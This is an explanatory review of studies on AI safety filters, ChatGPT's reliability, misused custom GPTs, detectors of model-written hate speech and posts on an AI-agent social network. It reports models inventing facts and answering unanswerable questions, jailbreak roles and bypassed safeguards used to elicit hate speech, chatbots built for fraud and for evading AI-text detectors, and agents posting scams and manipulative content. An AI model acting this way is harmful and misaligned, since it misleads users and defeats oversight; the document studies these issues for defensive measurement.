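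Many filters cannot process a whole story at once. *LLaVAShield* (2025), a study of moderation for long conversations with images, notes that OpenAI's moderation tool accepts only one image at a time. For such tools, the researchers joined a story's pictures into one tall image. They gave other models the pictures as an ordered set. Where they tried both methods, the table gives the better result.

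| Detector | Hateful stories caught (%) | Harmless stories flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5 | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.5 | 1.1 |
| Q16 | 34.9 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.9 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The top general-purpose models did far better than most of the tools built for safety. Among those tools, Q16 caught the most, at 34.9%. OpenAI's tool had done well on single images in the group's other 2026 study, but that performance did not carry over to this test.

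Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did better when the researchers had it describe the whole story before judging it, catching 80.2% of the unsafe stories and flagging 0.3% of the harmless ones. Extra training on 400 stories raised Qwen's recall from 25.9% to 78.9%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 0.4% to 5.9%. On the 25 stories whose plots it had not seen in training, its recall was 76.7% and its false-positive rate was 7.1%.

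Monitoring the conversation worked best. Before each new picture, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read all the user's prompts so far and could stop the session. This monitor caught 97.3% of the hateful sequences (107 of 110) and stopped 1.82% of the harmless ones (2 of 110). When the user supplied the first picture, it caught 92.6% of the hateful sequences and stopped no harmless ones. Only the company that runs the generator can use this method, because social media platforms see the finished pictures but not the prompts. The researchers did not test the monitor against users who know about it and try to get around it.

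### False alarms in everyday use

Half of the test sequences were hateful, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. If one session in 1,000 were hateful, a figure chosen only for illustration, 100,000 sessions would include 100 hateful ones and 99,900 harmless ones. At the measured rates, the monitor would correctly stop about 97 of the hateful sessions and wrongly stop about 1,800 of the harmless ones, so only about one stop in 20 would be justified.

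This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the harmless test stories were deliberately similar to hateful ones. Someone who wants a birthday card or a comic about a dog is much less likely to set off the monitor. The monitor also raised no false alarms on the 990 harmless stories for which users supplied the first picture. This suggests that a lower rate is possible, although those stories were versions of the same 55 plots.

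The 1.82% rate is also very uncertain, because it is based on two false alarms in 110 sequences. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 6.4%, or about 220 to 6,400 wrongly stopped sessions in the example. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the 110 sequences are 55 stories in two languages and so are not fully independent.

Only a test on ordinary conversations could settle this, and such tests are uncommon. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for safety filters, notes that existing test sets with images, audio or video consist mostly of unsafe requests, so it adds harmless ones. In the example, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of all stops to be justified. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's rate is no higher than that, a company would need to run it on about 3,000 ordinary sessions without a false alarm.

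## Measuring the reliability and misuse of ChatGPT and other text systems

The group's large-scale work on ChatGPT began with *In ChatGPT We Trust?* (2023), which measured ordinary wrong answers. Shen, Chen and colleagues put 5,695 questions from ten public test sets to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model that then powered most of ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run, they asked every question five times and averaged the scores. They tested GPT-4 on a random sample of 1,000 questions because OpenAI's usage limits for it were tighter. Both models are now long out of date.

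Some questions required a yes or no or a choice from a list, while others required a phrase from a passage or a free-form answer. The researchers sorted the questions into eight domains, including history, medicine and law, with the help of a topic-modelling program.

ChatGPT did worst in law and science. On questions that asked for a phrase from a passage, its score in law was 12 points below its overall average, compared with 2 to 4 points below on the other three formats. In one example, ChatGPT wrote that the victim in a US domestic violence case can choose to drop the charges, which is wrong once a prosecutor is involved. The researchers acknowledge that law was one of the less well-represented domains, so the size of its deficit is uncertain. They also read the answers to 100 randomly chosen questions and found invented facts in 6.8% of those answers.

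### Role instructions and small changes in wording

Developers can give ChatGPT a role before the user asks anything, for example "You are a helpful assistant". Helpful roles mostly raised its test scores a little. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5 got 76.6% right with no role and 78.1% with the role of an expert. A role that called for convincing but wrong answers cut this to 37.1% and barely affected the score on a reading test (83.5%, against 84.6% with no role). A role that users had written to get round ChatGPT's restrictions lowered the reading score to 65.1% but the common-sense score only to 72.1%. A developer could not have predicted these effects from the text of the role, so Shen and colleagues recommend testing a role before using it.

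To test how sensitive ChatGPT is to wording, the researchers took 65 questions it had answered correctly and added typos, swapped in synonyms or paraphrased them. Simple synonyms almost never led to a wrong answer, but paraphrases did so for 65% of the common-sense questions. In one case, changing "assists" to "assist" led to a wrong answer.

These rates probably exaggerate the problem. One paraphrase turned a question about how birds help a tree by carrying away its fruit into "bird helps the tree", which is a different question. The researchers also allowed up to ten attempts per question, which gave ChatGPT's normal variation more chances to produce an error. And 65 questions are very few for five test sets, with the published rates implying that one set contributed only seven.

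### Questions that have no answer

Of the 5,695 questions, 410 were unanswerable, most because the accompanying passage did not contain the answer. GPT-3.5 recognised 26.63% of these and GPT-4 only 14.29%. Shen and colleagues took this as a sign that newer models alone would not make ChatGPT reliable.

The comparison between the two models is weak. Judging by the share of unanswerable questions in the full dataset, the GPT-4 sample held only about 70, of which GPT-4 recognised about ten (14.29%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 24%). Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the models, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 22 points. The GPT-3.5 figure also appears to cover all 410 questions, in which case the models were tested on different sets of questions.

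The prompts are a further problem because they offered no way to decline. For the passage questions, which made up 356 of the 410, the prompt required a one-word answer and its position in the text, in a fixed format. A model that follows instructions more closely will guess more often under such a prompt. GPT-4 also declined fewer of the answerable questions (0.28%, against 1.69% for GPT-3.5), which fits this explanation. Still, assigning GPT-3.5 a role with instructions to refuse questions it was unsure about raised its recognition rate only to 29.36%, so the prompts were not the only problem.

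More recent tests show that newer models have the same weakness. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that larger models were little better at declining unanswerable questions. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at this, by 24% on average, even in maths and science. The benchmark pairs unanswerable questions with answerable ones, so a model cannot score well by declining everything, as *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to say when it is not.

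*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 21 models on invented terms and names, where any information a model gives must be made up. Six of the models were given the full test of more than 60,000 items. Gemma 3 made something up 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 only 7.3%. The six models went wrong 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, but 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Some of the better scores may reflect general caution, because models that declined to answer more often about invented things also tended to do so about real ones.

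The prompt had an even larger effect in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tested three leading vision-language models. With standard prompts, the models answered nearly every unanswerable question. A strongly worded instruction to decline raised their success rate on such questions from 1% to 41%. This result makes it more likely that the 2023 prompts also lowered ChatGPT's scores. The models in *AbstentionBench* and *PhantomBench* date from 2025 or earlier, so neither test covers the strongest models of late 2026.

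### Misused chatbots in OpenAI's store

The group's next large measurement study examined deliberate misuse of ChatGPT. In November 2023, OpenAI began letting users build customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and opened a store for them two months later. In *GPTracker*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) followed this store for eight months in 2024.

The store has no public list of its chatbots, so the researchers searched it for each of the 10,000 most common English words and repeated the search every two weeks. By late October they had found 755,297 chatbots. They counted a chatbot as misused if its name, description or suggested opening questions showed that it broke OpenAI's rules.

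They did this in three steps:

1. GPT-4o mini read these texts and scored each chatbot's risk for every kind of forbidden use. It did so three times, and the researchers took the average.
2. To choose a cut-off, two of them labelled 459 chatbots with scores between 0.5 and 1 by hand. A cut-off of 0.70 gave the best balance, with a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.83.
3. Two authors read all 3,166 chatbots above the cut-off and kept only those that both judged to be misused. That left 2,051.

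The last step makes the final list much more reliable than the automatic scores, since the researchers rejected about a third of the candidates. The recall of 0.83 is less reassuring because all 459 chatbots scored at least 0.5, so the figure leaves out any misused chatbot with a lower score. The researchers also drew about 50 chatbots from each score band, regardless of the band's size. If the lower bands contained many more chatbots, as seems likely, the cut-off missed more than 17% of the misused ones.

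| Kind of misuse | Chatbots |
|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 |
| Fraud | 544 |
| Economic harm | 338 |
| Pornography | 174 |
| Physical harm | 156 |
| Malware | 148 |
| Hate speech | 123 |
| Privacy violation | 50 |
| Political lobbying | 26 |
| Government decisions | 8 |

Some chatbots appear in more than one row. Like the group's image categories, these categories are based on a company's rules, so they cover very different things. Economic harm includes sports betting tips, and many of the fraud chatbots rewrite AI-generated text so that detectors will not recognise it. One builder made 97 of these rewriting chatbots in four hours. The most popular misused chatbot also rewrote text this way and had about 300,000 recorded interactions. The averages in the paper imply that it accounted for about 40% of all use of the 2,051 misused chatbots, and most of the others had few users.

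The researchers also checked whether the chatbots worked as advertised. They sent the builders' suggested questions to the 1,314 misused chatbots that had them, producing 4,579 conversations with 28,464 messages, including internal ones that users do not see. In conversations where the chatbot used no extra tools, the share of questions answered ranged from 46% for hate speech to 94% for government decisions. These rates do not show how much the customisation contributed, because ordinary ChatGPT might have answered many of the same questions.

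The researchers reported 1,804 chatbots to OpenAI on 11 September 2024. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, the largest wave of removals in the period. The researchers reported another 247 in November. They found only five builders who had put up a new misused chatbot after an earlier one was removed.

### Why 0.27% is not a prevalence estimate

Using one procedure, the group detected 2,051 misused chatbots among the 755,297 it found, or 0.27%. The true share could be quite different, because English search words do not give a random sample of the store and OpenAI was already removing some misused chatbots before the group could find them. Above all, the method depends on builders announcing what they are doing.

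The paper shows that some chatbots hide a harmful purpose. In a separate check, the researchers ran the web addresses linked to all the chatbots through a security scanner and found 50 malicious sites, mostly phishing or malware, linked to 446 chatbots. Most of these chatbots looked like legitimate services, such as trading platforms. The check did not cover chatbots that hide their purpose and link to no website.

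An earlier study that Shen and colleagues cite also suggests a higher figure. Su and colleagues reviewed 1,000 GPTs by hand and found eight (0.8%) that were misused, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 1.6% if the sample was random. But the two teams may have defined misuse differently, and a narrower definition that left out betting tips would lower the group's figure.

### Hate speech written by language models

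Companies use automatic detectors to remove hate speech from training data and to check new models, but most developers trained these detectors on text written by people. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 7,838 texts about 34 social groups, written by six language models and labelled by hand. About 91% of the hateful texts came from models whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed.

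The best detector scored 0.86 on a version of F1 that averages the results for hateful and harmless texts. Google's Perspective, which the group had used to pick toxic 4chan posts for its image research, scored 0.82 overall, but its score fell from 0.88 on texts by GPT-3.5 to 0.62 on texts by GPT-4. Much of this drop came from false alarms, with Perspective wrongly flagging more than half of GPT-4's harmless texts. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5.

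Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, independently repeated the study and largely confirmed the detector results, including the weakness on GPT-4. They also gave the same prompts to newer models. Two recent OpenAI models produced no hate speech, even with the original study's techniques for bypassing safeguards. Developers have had time to block those techniques, so others might still work on these models. A small open model from the French company Mistral produced hate speech in 1,253 of 1,836 attempts, the most of any model tested. Another language model did most of the labelling, and it agreed with human labels on 87.6% of a sample of 900 texts.

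### A social network of AI agents

In January 2026 the group got the chance to study text posted by AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 44,411 posts from the first five days of Moltbook, a social network for these agents, for *Humans welcome to observe*. GPT-5.2 labelled the posts by topic and harmfulness, after matching human labels on 91.86% of a test sample of 381 posts.

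It labelled 73.01% of the posts safe. Another 8.41% were "edgy", which the researchers define as provocative but harmless. The remaining 19% or so were toxic (10.44%), manipulative (6.71%) or malicious (1.43%). Malicious posts include scams and attempts to steal passwords, and were most common in discussions of money and cryptocurrency, at 6.34%. Of the posts about technology, 93.11% were safe, compared with 39.74% of those about politics, although there were only 624 political posts.

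The figure for malicious posts is the least certain. At a rate of 1.43%, the test sample would have contained only five or six such posts, far too few to show how well GPT-5.2 recognises them.

The percentages also don't show how many agents behaved badly. More than 12,000 agents were active on the site, but one of them wrote about a tenth of the dataset, 4,535 nearly identical posts with slogans such as "No more humans". If GPT-5.2 labelled none of these posts safe, they make up 38% of all the posts it didn't label safe. Some of the posters may also have been human. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported for the Associated Press that some people appeared to be posing as AI on the site.
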